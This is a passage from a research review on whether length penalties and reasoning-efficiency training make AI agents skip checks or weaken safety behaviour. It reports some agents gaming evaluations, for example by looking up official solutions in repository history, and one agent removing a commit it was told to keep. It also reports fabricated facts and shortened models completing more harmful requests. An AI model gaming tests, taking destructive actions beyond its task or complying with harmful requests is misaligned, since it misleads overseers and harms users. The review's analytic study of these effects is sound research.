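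On logic puzzles, the lazy penalty raised accuracy from 79% to 93% and cut the final model's answers from 2,632 tokens to 535. Arora and Zanette's penalty reduced accuracy to 68% in the same test. The gains in maths were smaller. In one of three maths set-ups, average accuracy rose from 47.2% to 48.0%, with answers about a third shorter over the course of training.

This is good evidence that a penalty can make reasoning much shorter without making answers worse. The directory task shows that this only partly carries over to agents. The rollouts that checked before deleting were 400 tokens longer than those that didn't, so under the logic experiment's tolerance of 200 tokens, their bonus is −0.5 instead of 0.5. A tolerance of 400 or more would have fully protected the check. But the penalty measures excess length from the shortest rollout that passed, which here is the one that deleted the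 directory without checking.

### RACE: removing an agent's reasoning one step at a time

A penalty on the whole trajectory also doesn't show which reasoning was wasted. *When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACE, a method for identifying wasted reasoning step by step. It builds on the observation that reasoning can stay useful after the step in which the agent wrote it. For example, an agent that has planned to find a file, look up an address and send the file doesn't have to plan again before each action.

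To measure this, they took successful trajectories from the model Qwen3.5-9B and deleted all reasoning after a certain step, leaving the actions and their results in place. The model then chose each later action four times. The remaining reasoning was sometimes enough for only the next action and sometimes for several more.

Generating actions again and again is slow, so RACE uses a faster measure. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write. Cheng and colleagues take the logarithm of the probability of each token in the original action and average them. If this average hardly falls when the reasoning is gone, the model would usually still have chosen the same action. The procedure then runs as follows:

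1. Take a successful trajectory and compute this likelihood for every action, with all the reasoning in place.
2. Remove the reasoning at the second step (the first step always keeps its own). Recompute the likelihood of that step's action and of every later action.
3. If none of them has fallen by more than 0.001, leave the reasoning out. Otherwise put it back.
4. Go on to the next step, keeping the removals made so far.

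The threshold is strict for any one removal. If the deletion command is 20 tokens long, its total log probability can fall by at most 0.02, so the model remains at least 98% as likely to write it. However, each removal is compared with the already trimmed trajectory, so small falls can add up. After ten removals, the command could be as much as 18% less likely than in the original trajectory.

The model first learns to imitate trimmed versions of successful trajectories from a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Then, during reinforcement learning, RACE runs the same procedure on the model's own successful rollouts. Where it finds removable reasoning, it gives the reasoning tokens no credit for the success and adds a training term that teaches the model to close its reasoning block immediately. Failed rollouts get ordinary GRPO updates. RACE's reward contains no length penalty, so it is an alternative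 to one, but it trains the behavior that a well-made penalty is supposed to produce.

Cheng and colleagues tested RACE on four benchmarks: ScienceWorld (school science experiments in a text simulation), WebShop (purchases from a simulated shop), AppWorld (errands in simulated everyday apps) and DeepSearch (questions that require searching). The table compares RACE with ordinary fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

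| Benchmark | Success, ordinary training | Success, RACE | Reasoning tokens per task | Cut in reasoning | Steps with no reasoning under RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 74.6% | 73.3% | 2,073 → 1,403 | 32.3% | 70% |
| WebShop | 52.0% | 53.4% | 2,702 → 535 | 80.2% | 56% |
| AppWorld | 65.3% | 65.1% | 3,545 → 1,900 | 46.4% | 52% |
| DeepSearch | 35.8% | 35.0% | 2,163 → 822 | 62.0% | 6% |

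The differences in success are small, and on AppWorld the gap is one task out of 585. During reinforcement learning on ScienceWorld, the agent skipped reasoning at more steps but reasoned longer at the steps where it still reasoned, with the average rising from 132 tokens to 273. That average rose less on AppWorld and fell on the other two benchmarks.

The cuts can remove too much reasoning. When Cheng and colleagues let removable reasoning keep its share of credit, the WebShop agent's reasoning fell to 124 tokens per task and its success rate fell to 46.0%.

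AdaptThink, a cruder method that Cheng and colleagues adapted from single questions to agents, adds a bonus of up to 0.05 to the reward of a successful run, in proportion to the share of steps with no reasoning. It completed 68.7% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 65.1% for RACE, a difference of 21 tasks, but used about 25% more reasoning tokens. RACE had the higher success rate on the other three benchmarks. AppWorld has only 147 training tasks, which Cheng and colleagues suspect makes reinforcement learning there less stable. The result is still a reason for caution about how much RACE's finer test contributes.

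Comparisons between off-the-shelf models also suggest that much of agents' reasoning is redundant. On AppWorld, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 91.1% of tasks with about 1,000 reasoning tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 completed 77.6% with over 17,000. GPT-5.5 may be the more capable model, but its success evidently didn't depend on long reasoning.

One published AppWorld trajectory shows what the trained agent does before an action it can't undo. A user asks it to email a birth certificate to her husband. The agent first reasons about what it needs, logs in and finds the file without reasoning, then reasons briefly about how to find the husband's contact details. Once it has his address, it reasons about the recipient and the attachment and creates a draft. It then sends the draft with an empty reasoning block.

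In the WebShop example, the agent likewise clicks "Buy Now" on a box of chocolates without reasoning, but only after noticing that the product description didn't mention individual wrapping and finding that detail on another page. In both cases, the final action looks careless only if one ignores the earlier steps. These examples are the best support for the view that an agent can skip deliberation without skipping a check, although Cheng and colleagues chose them to show the method working.

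### Other ways to decide what an agent can skip

RACE treats reasoning as unnecessary if the same actions stay likely without it. Other methods define waste differently.

In *Think Fast and Slow*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose among four depths of thinking at each step, from an immediate response to comparing the likely results of several actions. For every step of a successful trajectory, their method, CogRouter, regenerates the thinking at all four depths while keeping the action fixed. It then gives more credit to the depths that make the model most confident in that action. By this measure, thinking is unnecessary if it doesn't increase the model's confidence in the action it took.

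With a seven-billion-parameter model, CogRouter succeeded on 82.3% of tasks in two text simulations. Ordinary GRPO reached 68.3% and used more than twice as many tokens. GRPO training did not encourage brevity, and most of the agents' steps ended up at the deepest level. This supports the claim that agents overthink unless training discourages it. Yang and colleagues also criticize AdaptThink for encouraging agents to skip thinking just as strongly at every step, whatever the step requires.

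CogRouter's agent thought less and less as a task went on. In ScienceWorld it used the shallowest level for 48.5% of steps at the beginning and 94.8% at the end. That makes sense in a simulation where the agent settles on a plan early and carries it out in the last steps. But in the directory task, the birth certificate errand and the chocolate purchase, the action that is hardest to undo comes at or near the end.

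Jung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning*, replace written reasoning with latent reasoning, a few steps of computation inside the model that produce no text. Their agent first learns to reproduce the actions of successful runs using four latent steps, then learns when to write its reasoning out. In proportion to its share of latent steps, a successful run gains up to 0.3 in reward and a failed run loses up to 0.3. Under this scheme, written reasoning counts as unnecessary if the task succeeds without it.

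The method cut generated tokens by 43.6% in a search agent, whose accuracy fell by one point, and by 84.6% in a tool-using model, whose accuracy rose by three. On most of the search benchmarks, the remaining written reasoning was concentrated in the first turn, where the agent planned its search. Of the methods here, this one comes closest to removing only the words, because the model still does some computation before each action. But the latent steps can't be read, and Jung and colleagues recommend keeping written reasoning, or adding other logging, when the stakes are high.

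*Doing More with Less Tokens* applies the success-first idea to coding agents. Its method, HERO, ignores efficiency until more than 60% of the rollouts on a task succeed, and then phases it in. HERO compares a rollout's token use only with that of other rollouts with the same outcome, so the agent can't score well by failing with few tokens. A final rule prevents efficiency from making the signal negative for a success or positive for a failure.

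HERO also discourages individual turns in which the model's output was unusually predictable. Its developers found that such turns more often contained what they call unproductive behavior: repeating the previous tool call exactly, only reading and searching for 15 turns or more, or calling a tool wrongly. CogRouter does nearly the opposite, treating a confident action as a sign that the agent thought about it to the right depth. The two measures differ in detail, but it seems unlikely that both reliably indicate whether a step needed thought.

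Averaged over three model sizes and two benchmarks, HERO's agents resolved 42.2% of software issues, up from 37.4% before training, and used 39.8% fewer tokens than agents trained with GRPO. On one benchmark, the smallest model resolved 40.0% of issues with the rules that put success first and 29.2% without them, which was fewer than before any training. The same experiments include one of the few tests of Arora and Zanette's standard penalty on agents. It left the success rate on that benchmark unchanged and cut tokens by only 6% compared with GRPO.

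| Method | What counts as unnecessary | What it saved | Where it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, Cheng and colleagues | Reasoning whose removal leaves the same actions likely | 32–80% of reasoning tokens | Simulated science, shop and apps; search |
| CogRouter, Yang and colleagues | Thinking that adds no confidence in the action taken | 62% of output tokens | Simulated household and science tasks |
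| Latent reasoning, Jung and colleagues | Written reasoning, if the task succeeds without it | 44% (search), 85% (tool use) of output tokens | Question answering; requests needing one or more function calls |
| HERO, *Doing More with Less Tokens* | Tokens beyond the typical run with the same outcome; very predictable turns | 40% of all tokens, including input | Software issues |

Putting success first doesn't protect the check in the directory task. All four rollouts succeed, so HERO applies its efficiency term at full strength. If we ignore the adjustment for individual turns and count only the tokens the agent writes, the short rollouts get an advantage of +0.3 and the long ones get −0.3, which the final rule raises to zero. Training then never directly discourages the check, but it keeps making runs without it more likely, so runs with it become rarer.

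### When reasoning changes one action in a thousand

All of these methods evaluate reasoning by whether the agent would still take the same action or still succeed without it. That test is sensible for most reasoning, but it is weakest for a check that nearly always confirms what the agent was about to do.

Suppose an agent reaches the deletion in 1,000 successful runs and deliberates each time. In 999 runs, it finds no problem and deletes the directory. In the other, it works out that the directory holds the only copy of some records, and it saves a copy first. RACE would probably remove the reasoning from the 999 runs, because the deletion was the obvious next command. It would keep the reasoning in the remaining run, because without it the agent would have been much less likely to save a copy.

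But when the agent decides whether to reason, it does not yet know which kind of run it is in. If nothing it has seen distinguishes the dangerous case, a model that imitates these examples will reason before about one deletion in a thousand, at random, and will miss the danger 99.9% of the time. If an earlier file listing had shown something unusual, the agent could learn to stop and think when it sees such a listing, but it would need enough examples, and one in a thousand is very few.

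A defender can fairly answer that a check which changes one action in a thousand is usually a waste. Under the break-even rule, whether it is a waste depends on the loss it prevents, and none of the four methods measures that loss. A deletion command can have the same likelihood whether it targets a disposable test folder or a company's only backup.

Relying on successful trajectories makes this worse if the automatic test passes despite the lost records. RACE then treats the deletion as the correct action and removes any reasoning the agent would not need in order to repeat it.

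Excluding failed runs from the confidence weighting makes practical sense. When Yang and colleagues included them, success in one simulation dropped from 92.5% to 83.0%. The change penalized confident actions in failed runs more heavily, and the agent reduced that penalty by hardly thinking at all. But if the weighting excludes failures, the method can't learn which of them deeper thinking would have prevented. Training still lowers the score of everything the agent did in a failed run, but it doesn't single out the check the agent skipped.

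CogRouter has a further problem because it measures confidence in the chosen action. Useful deliberation before a deletion often raises doubts. An agent that considers who else might use the directory, and then deletes it, may end up less sure of the command than an agent that never considered this. CogRouter would give more credit to the second agent's thinking. In a maze or a science puzzle, confidence and good judgment probably go together most of the time. They are more likely to diverge where the agent's first impulse is usually right but occasionally disastrous.

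The same assumption appears in work on single questions. *ShorterBetter* (2025) defines the optimal length for a prompt as the shortest at which the model reliably gives a sufficiently correct answer. The developer must choose what success rate counts as reliable. If it is 99%, a length that fails once in 200 attempts counts as reliable, regardless of how serious the failure is, from a wrong sum to a lost archive.

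### Whether any of the tests contain irreversible harm

None of the benchmarks in these studies includes harm an agent could do that would outlast the test. ScienceWorld and the household simulation are text games. A search agent has little to damage, and the tool-use benchmark compares the agent's function calls with reference calls. Coding agents work on copies of real software projects and are scored on whether the tests pass.

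AppWorld comes closest, since its agents can delete files, send messages and pay people. But according to *ProST* (2025), it uses abstract versions of nine apps, and hand-written checks of the final database determine whether the agent succeeded. Unwanted damage counts only if one of those checks covers it. Researchers have begun to look for gaps in the checks. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) audits 48 AppWorld tasks in which the agent changes data. The audit depends on resetting each task to its starting state, which isn't possible after a real email reaches the wrong person.

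Some of these simulated actions would be hard to reverse in real life, such as buying the wrong product or emailing a private document to a stranger. In the benchmark, such a mistake at worst makes the agent fail one task, as a misspelled file name might. Cheng and colleagues instructed the AppWorld agent to avoid collateral damage but also never to ask the user for confirmation, so an agent that checked with its user before a doubtful deletion would have been disobeying.

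The tests are also too small to reveal rare failures. If one task in a thousand contained a hazard that an agent could catch only by deliberating, there would be a 56% chance that none of AppWorld's 585 test tasks contained one. If one task did, missing the hazard would lower the success rate by 0.17 percentage points, the same as the gap between RACE and ordinary training.

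## Whether shorter reasoning means fewer checks before acting

Critics and defenders of length penalties agree that models write less under them but disagree about what the models leave out. An agent can check an action by reasoning about its effects or by taking an extra step first, such as reading a file before editing it. A penalty that mostly removes repetition should leave both kinds of check in place, but if it removes whatever seldom changes the result, checks should be among the first things it removes.

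Few experiments directly test whether shorter reasoning means fewer checks before acting. Studies that trained a model with a length penalty tested it on single questions, while studies of agents compared settings, edited the agent's reasoning or examined logs.

### Counting the words that signal a check

The simplest measure of checking is how often a model writes words like "recheck". While *Leash* (2025) trained a model with an adaptive length penalty, the average answer shrank from 16,900 tokens to 6,200. Expressions such as "recheck" and "re-evaluate" fell from 9.38 per answer to 3.62, then rose slightly to 3.69. The paper interprets this as the model dropping excessive self-verification and keeping what was necessary. But the rate per thousand tokens hardly changed, going from about 0.56 to 0.60, so the penalty cut these expressions roughly in proportion to the rest of the answer.

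Word counts are weak evidence of checking, because a model can write "let me recheck" without checking anything. Word counts also don't distinguish useful checks from useless ones. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that models check too uniformly, and should check often where errors are likely and rarely where earlier evidence gives high confidence. That is sensible advice for maths, but an agent that followed it would decide when to check based on difficulty and ignore the stakes.

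### A spelling test and a refactoring test

In early 2026, two researchers studied whether a length penalty changes how a model checks. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 2,400 maths problems using Arora and Zanette's formula, which penalizes length only in correct answers. The model's accuracy on a 2025 maths competition held up. They then gave it tasks unlike any in its training.

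In one task, the model had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens, which contained just one, "independant". Before training, it answered correctly 94% of the time, by reciting the text and checking every word. After 100 training steps with α at 0.4, it answered correctly 84% of the time. In half of the wrong answers, the model decided at the start to go through the text paragraph by paragraph, which used far fewer tokens, and it reported no errors. When the researchers told the model to go step by step, it returned to checking every word.

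The result is suggestive but rests on only 100 attempts per model. A ten-point drop is about 2.3 standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about one time in fifty. Half of the wrong answers is only about eight attempts. The 94% comes from the model before any reinforcement learning, so training without a length penalty might also have caused some of the drop.

Still, it is the kind of change that critics predict. The model could still check every word but was less likely to do so without a reminder, which fits the idea that a penalty changes habits but not knowledge. It also chose the quicker method before examining any of the text in its reasoning. The quicker method would have given the right answer on a text with no errors, so a test made up mostly of such texts would hardly have shown the difference.

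The other task supports the milder view. The researchers gave the model the code for a class, which groups related functions called methods. The model had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any other method that used it and return the complete code. They ran each task 50 times with the original model, a copy trained without a length penalty and their most compressed model, which had trained for 100 steps with α at 0.4 and 60 more at 0.6.

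On two of the tasks, the compressed model's accuracy fell sharply. It wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the old method had been. Then it often stopped, leaving out all the later methods. None of them used the moved method, so none needed changing. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method did need updating, performance recovered completely.

The model had left out code it only needed to copy and had done the work that required thought. That is much less worrying than missing a necessary change, though the user had asked for the complete code. The omission is harmless in a chat window, but an agent that wrote this output over the original file would delete working methods.

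The researchers found no seriously harmful side effects overall. Judged by a language model on 100 real chat requests, the penalized model and the copy trained without a penalty showed almost no difference in made-up facts, confusion, tone or amount of information. The penalized model did refuse more bluntly and acknowledge planted hints more openly. The researchers tested only small models, and none of the tasks involved an agent using tools.

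### When one detail changes the answer

There is a clearer loss in *StartLux-Decision*, in which Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained decision models. A decision model chooses among fixed options and gives each a probability, which other software can use, for example, to approve an agent's tool call or send a case to a person. Their AutoThink models answer immediately if they are at least 90% confident and otherwise reason first.

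The reward for reasoning was

r = S(after) − S(before) − 0.0001 · max(0, n − B)

S scores the model's probabilities against the correct answer, before and after it reasons. The number of reasoning tokens is n, and B is the number of tokens the model can use without a penalty. With B at 512, reasoning for 2,100 tokens incurs a penalty of about 0.16. Under the main scoring rule that Zhuang and colleagues used, going from an even split between two options to certainty in the right one gains about 0.22, so the penalty cancels most of the gain. With B at 3,072, the same reasoning incurs no penalty.

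The models were tested on DecisionPivot, a set of 7,800 computer-generated questions in 13 families, including schedule conflicts, company policies and whether a tool call is valid. Most of the questions come in pairs that differ in a single detail, which changes the correct answer. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly.

One policy in the benchmark sends any data export under a legal hold to a human reviewer, except exports of fewer than 100 records. A model that overlooks the exception will still be right about large exports. If it overlooked the deciding detail every time, it could answer half of all the questions correctly without getting both questions in any pair right. For an export of eight records, the largest AutoThink model at first assigned a 57% probability to sending the case to a reviewer. After 159 tokens of reasoning, it had found the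 exception and assigned 99.5% to approval.

The table shows the results for the four-billion-parameter model. The ordinary test has about 3,000 unseen questions of the same kind as the training data.

| Training | Reasoning tokens, ordinary test | Accuracy, ordinary test | Pair accuracy, DecisionPivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,140 | 74.4% | 60.4% |
| No length penalty | 1,186 | 74.5% | 61.7% |
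| Budget of 3,072 tokens | 722 | 74.8% | 59.9% |
| Budget of 2,048 tokens | 677 | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| Budget of 512 tokens | 511 | 74.6% | 52.9% |

The fairest baseline for the 512-token budget is the model that had the same reinforcement learning without a length penalty. Pair accuracy was 52.9% with the budget, compared with 61.7% for that baseline. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, accuracy fell by 7.5 points, and reasoning on DecisionPivot fell by roughly half from about 2,100 tokens. On the ordinary test, all of these versions scored within 0.6 points of each other. A developer who ran only that test would have concluded that the tight budget cut reasoning by more than half without hurting performance.

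The larger budgets came close to shortening reasoning without losing accuracy, as defenders describe. With 3,072 tokens, the difference in accuracy from the original model was within the margin of error. But with 2,048 tokens, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on questions where the original model had needed between 2,048 and 4,095 tokens, although it rose by 2.5 points on those where the model had used fewer than 512.

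Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the nine-billion-parameter model's reasoning on DecisionPivot ran into the 4,096-token limit, and many long traces were repetitive loops. Training with the length penalty and its 3,072-token budget made the model finish far more often and raised its pair accuracy from 53.3% to 59.9%. The largest model already reasoned briefly, and its accuracy barely changed, from 87.2% to 86.9%.

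This is better evidence than the spelling test because it compares several budgets on thousands of questions. It shows that too tight a penalty can remove reasoning the model needed to notice a decisive detail, and that a looser penalty largely avoids this. An agent deleting a directory is in a similar position if one fact, such as a program still using it, makes the deletion wrong.

The similarity is limited because the budget hurt performance on questions that take a lot of computation. The deletion is easy, and the agent may not reason about it at all. AutoThink's confidence threshold is closer to that situation. The largest model answered 39% of DecisionPivot questions without reasoning and got 96% of them right. It treated the other 4%, about 120 questions, as routine and got them wrong. The developers chose that threshold, so it isn't a result of the length penalty.

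### What agents do at lower effort

Effort levels offer an indirect way to study length penalties in agents. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note that developers who disclose their methods create these levels largely through rewards that depend on length. They also report that Moonshot penalizes Kimi K3 in agentic tasks for trajectories that exceed a token budget, which covers what the model writes in its tool calls as well as its reasoning. An extra command to check something would therefore use some of the budget.

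Sun and colleagues ran eight models at different effort levels on the same tasks and had Claude Sonnet 5 label what the agents did. On a set of software issues, all eight models verified their work more at high effort than at low effort. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both settings, it averaged 6.6 verification steps at low effort and 12.3 at high effort.

Lower effort seems to mean fewer checks, in this case about half as many. It is harder to tell whether the missing checks mattered. Tasks that an agent passes at both levels can't show that the extra checks helped, because the agent also passed with fewer. On tasks that it failed at both levels, Claude Sonnet 5 also verified more at high effort, 5.5 times versus 4.3, but still failed.

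More reasoning can also lead an agent to do more damage. When GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository, it verified more at maximum effort, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit that the task required it to keep. Its run at lower effort passed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol looked up the official solution in the repository's history on 75.0% of software issues at extra-high effort, compared with 15.9% at low effort. Sun and colleagues ran each agentic task only once per effort level, so the GLM-5.2 result could be bad luck, but it shows that an agent can do more verification without being more cautious.

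An agent that skips planning because its reasoning is turned off may act many more times, and each action is another chance to do harm. On tasks that it solved at every reasoning level, GPT-5.6-luna needed 21.5 model calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort.

Which reasoning an agent loses may matter more than how much it loses. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* by editing Kimi K3's reasoning while it worked. At each turn, a second language model marked text that repeated known information or didn't advance the task. The software then deleted that text and made Kimi K3 choose its action again.

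| Reasoning deleted | Software issues solved (SWE-bench Verified) | Tool-use tasks solved (MCP-Atlas) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and padding only (41% and 46% of the reasoning) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

Defenders of length penalties can point to the middle row, where the agent solved about as many software issues as before with more than two-fifths of its reasoning removed. The last row supports critics because it shows how much the remaining reasoning contributed. However, the experiment involved no training, and a length penalty doesn't include a judge that marks which sentences are safe to drop.

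The judge can also be wrong. In a separate test on MCP-Atlas, Zeng and colleagues removed the text marked as waste after the first turn, typically about 111 tokens, and let the agent continue. Its success rate fell from 75.3% to 65.6%; nine tasks got worse and none improved. Removing the marked text after later turns made little or no difference. A check before the agent deletes something could easily look like repetition, since the agent often checks by going over what the user asked for and what it has already found.

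### Claude Code in spring 2026

In early 2026, Anthropic made several changes to Claude Code that reduced or removed reasoning and text, and users complained that its work had got worse. The episode shows what happened when a widely used agent had less room to reason, but not what a length penalty does in training. The changes were to settings, prompts and software, and did not affect the underlying model weights, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

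| Start | Change | End |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | The model decides for itself how long to think (adaptive thinking) | Still the default in April |
| March 4 | Default effort lowered from high to medium | April 7 |
| March 26 | A bug keeps discarding earlier reasoning in sessions that have been idle for over an hour | April 10 |
| April 16 | Prompt limits text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100 | April 20 |

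Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze. In its internal tests, Claude was slightly less intelligent and much faster at medium effort on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less capable, and most stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The company later called the change the wrong tradeoff.

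Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions from the word limit. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop in coding quality for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. As with the 512-token budget, the first tests had missed the problem. Anthropic doesn't say whether the agent had checked less.

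A user's logs provide more direct evidence about checking. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on an analysis that appeared to come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. The analysis concluded that Claude no longer researched before making changes. The full text, which benvanik (2026) posted online in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covers 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 sessions.

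| Period | File reads per edit | Edits to files the agent had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| March 8 to 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% |

Reading a file before changing it is a check, and by this measure the agent checked far less. The cause is less clear. Most of the decline came before Anthropic lowered the default effort on March 4, and the agent was already down to 2.8 reads per edit in the week of February 16. The lower effort setting can therefore explain only the later, smaller part of the decline. The bug and the word limit came after the last period in the table, so they can't explain any of it.

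Adaptive thinking fits the dates better, since it became the default on February 9. But the user's work also changed. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February and ten or more in March, across many more projects. The first period contains only about 1,200 edits and the last about 15,000. The logs also stop on April 1, before Anthropic restored high effort, so we can't tell from them whether the agent went back to reading more. Claude wrote the analysis from the logs, according to the note benvanik added.

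The analysis also estimated that Claude's thinking had shrunk by about two-thirds by late February. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News that Anthropic had begun to hide the thinking text from users without reducing the thinking itself, and that the text's absence from saved transcripts had probably distorted the analysis. But he said that two other changes, adaptive thinking and medium effort, would have affected how long the model thought.

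His point about hidden text is a good reason to distrust the estimates of thinking length after early March, but it doesn't explain the change in reads per edit. The analysis counted those from tool calls, which remain visible when the thinking text is hidden. Fewer reads don't necessarily mean less care, though, because some of the missing reads may have been repeat reads of unchanged files, which Zeng and colleagues classify as waste. The analysis also found that Claude stopped to ask for unnecessary permission more often, which is hard to explain as a simple shift towards acting rashly.

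Cherny's later reply to another user comes closest to showing a real agent wrongly treating a step as routine. Posting as bcherny, he reported on five transcripts in which every request was sent at high effort. Claude had made up facts in them, including a version number for a payment service and a list of software packages. Claude had written no reasoning on the turns with made-up facts, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested that adaptive thinking had allotted too little reasoning to some turns.

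This closely matches the worry, because the model itself had decided which steps needed no thought. But the evidence is five transcripts that a dissatisfied user chose. Cherny didn't say how many other turns had no reasoning and were fine, and an efficient agent would have many. When the user switched off adaptive thinking, as Cherny advised, the results were still poor. Anthropic also hasn't said whether a length penalty contributed to how the model learned when to skip reasoning.

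### The missing measure of harm

None of these studies measured how much harm the skipped checks caused. In the spelling test and on DecisionPivot, the only consequence of overlooking something was a wrong answer. The log analysis counted edits to files the agent hadn't read, but not how many of those edits broke anything. Its closest measure of harm is the rate of user interruptions, which rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand tool calls. An interruption usually means the user noticed a problem in time, so the rate is a poor measure of the mistakes nobody noticed.

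The break-even rule for deliberation depends on how many failures a check prevents and how bad each failure is. The decision-model results give some idea of how many failures checks prevent, for hard questions and ordinary errors. None of the evidence measures how bad the failures are. The only plainly destructive action in this evidence happened in the run that did more checking, when GLM-5.2 removed a commit it had to keep.

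## Whether shortening reasoning weakens refusals and other safety behaviour

Most tests of a model's safety behavior measure how often it complies with requests it should refuse, such as a request for help with fraud. If a model relies on its reasoning to recognize these requests, a length penalty could make it comply more often. The evidence is mixed, and the results depend largely on how the developer shortened the reasoning and which responses count as safe.

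### Shortened models and their originals

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares models whose reasoning was shortened with the original models on two tests of harmful requests. This group is different from the one that edited Kimi K3's reasoning. HarmBench has 400 requests, and a second model judges whether each response is safe. AgentHarm gives an agent with tools harmful multi-step tasks and measures how often it completes them, so a lower score is safer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, the model on which the group could compare the most methods.

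| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses, HarmBench | Harmful tasks completed, AgentHarm | Average tokens, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 682 |
| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 61.7% | 553 |
| L1-Max | 58.0% | 61.3% | 505 |
| "Be concise" added to the prompt | 63.0% | 52.0% | 880 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 500 |
| Preference training | 65.0% | 55.4% | 648 |

L1 is the closest of these to a length penalty. Its developers used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers that match a requested length (Exact) or stay under it (Max). Both L1 versions responded safely to at least 40 fewer of the 400 HarmBench requests than the original model did, a difference of about three standard errors that is unlikely to be chance. The rise on AgentHarm is less certain because the test has only 176 tasks, all variants of 44 basic ones.

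Length alone doesn't explain these results. TokenSkip, which drops individual tokens from the reasoning, produced outputs as short as L1-Max's but lost 3.5 points on HarmBench, compared with L1-Max's 10.8. Instructing the model to be concise made it write more on HarmBench, and its score still fell by almost six points.

Zeng and colleagues tested several versions of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B in which developers had shortened the reasoning by merging the model's weights with those of another model. Two merging methods cut the average length on HarmBench by almost the same amount, from 1,378 tokens to 438 and 439. One of these versions responded safely 75.2% of the time and the other 64.0%, compared with 71.5% for the original.

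Other safety behavior didn't always change in the same direction as refusals. One test measured whether a model admitted that the accompanying text didn't answer a question. L1-Exact raised Qwen3-8B's score from 75.8% to 79.0% but lowered a much smaller model's from 51.0% to 34.6%. An agent needs this skill to notice that it doesn't know whether anything still uses a directory.

### Safe because the attempt failed

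An agent can have a lower completion rate on AgentHarm because it refused more often or because it tried to do the harmful tasks and failed more often. The instruction to be concise lowered the rate by 3.5 points, but we can't tell from the score which of these happened. L1's higher rate is ambiguous too, since an agent that is better at using tools would complete more harmful tasks even if it refused just as often.

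Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026; not the CogRouter developers) found in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* that this ambiguity can be serious. They tested ways of making reasoning models cheaper to run, such as storing the weights less precisely, deleting some of them, or discarding part of the stored record of earlier text. None of these methods trains a model to reason less, so the results aren't direct evidence about length penalties.

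Many of the more efficient models seemed safer when attacked, but much of this apparent safety came from lost ability. In one eight-billion-parameter model, discarding part of the stored text cut the average harm rating on one set of attacks from 2.92 to 0.78. It also cut the model's score on competition maths from 46.7% to 20.0%. When Yang and colleagues separated refusals from failed attempts, they found that the more efficient models rarely refused more often. Those that had lost part of the stored text refused less often and failed more often.

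This is a reason to be wary of claims that shorter reasoning makes a model safer, unless the study counts refusals separately. It also means that a model with shortened reasoning could become less willing to refuse without the score showing it, if the model lost enough ability at the same time.

### Preference training with no term for harm

The last row of the table is a model that Zeng and colleagues trained themselves, to show that developers can shorten reasoning without losing much safety. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training minimizes

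loss = −log σ(0.1 · (Δ_preferred − Δ_rejected))

where σ is the same sigmoid function as in Arora and Zanette's formula. For each answer, Δ is the log probability that the model in training gives it, minus the log probability that the original model gave it. The loss falls as the model comes to favor the preferred answer more strongly than the original did.

The pairs came from two general preference datasets, and Zeng and colleagues kept only those in which the better answer was also the shorter one. They call the method alignment-aware, but neither the loss nor the rule for choosing pairs explicitly accounts for harm. Safety could affect training only through what the original raters counted as quality. The comparison with the original model may also have helped by limiting how far the model moved from its earlier behavior.

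The trained Qwen3-8B used 19.3% fewer reasoning tokens on two maths sets, with accuracy within half a point of the original's. Its HarmBench score fell by 3.8 points and its AgentHarm score barely changed. These safety results look much better than L1's, possibly in part because training shortened the model's outputs less. On the HarmBench requests, its outputs were only 5% shorter than the original's, while L1's were 19% and 26% shorter. On two sets of hard competition problems, its reasoning got slightly longer.

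The same recipe worked better on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, making it both briefer and safer. Average length on HarmBench fell from 1,378 tokens to 376, and safe responses rose from 71.5% to 82.2%. Zeng and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the chosen pairs from that of DPO itself, so we can't tell whether favoring short answers helped or whether favoring good ones offset the harm from brevity.

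### What maths training does on its own

Zeng and colleagues suggest two ways that training a model to reason more briefly could weaken its refusals. The training might overwrite what the model learned earlier about refusing, or the model might lose the chance to consider harm in its reasoning. Only the second would be an effect of brevity, because the first could happen in any further training. L1 had also had a good deal of maths training that the original Qwen3-8B had not.

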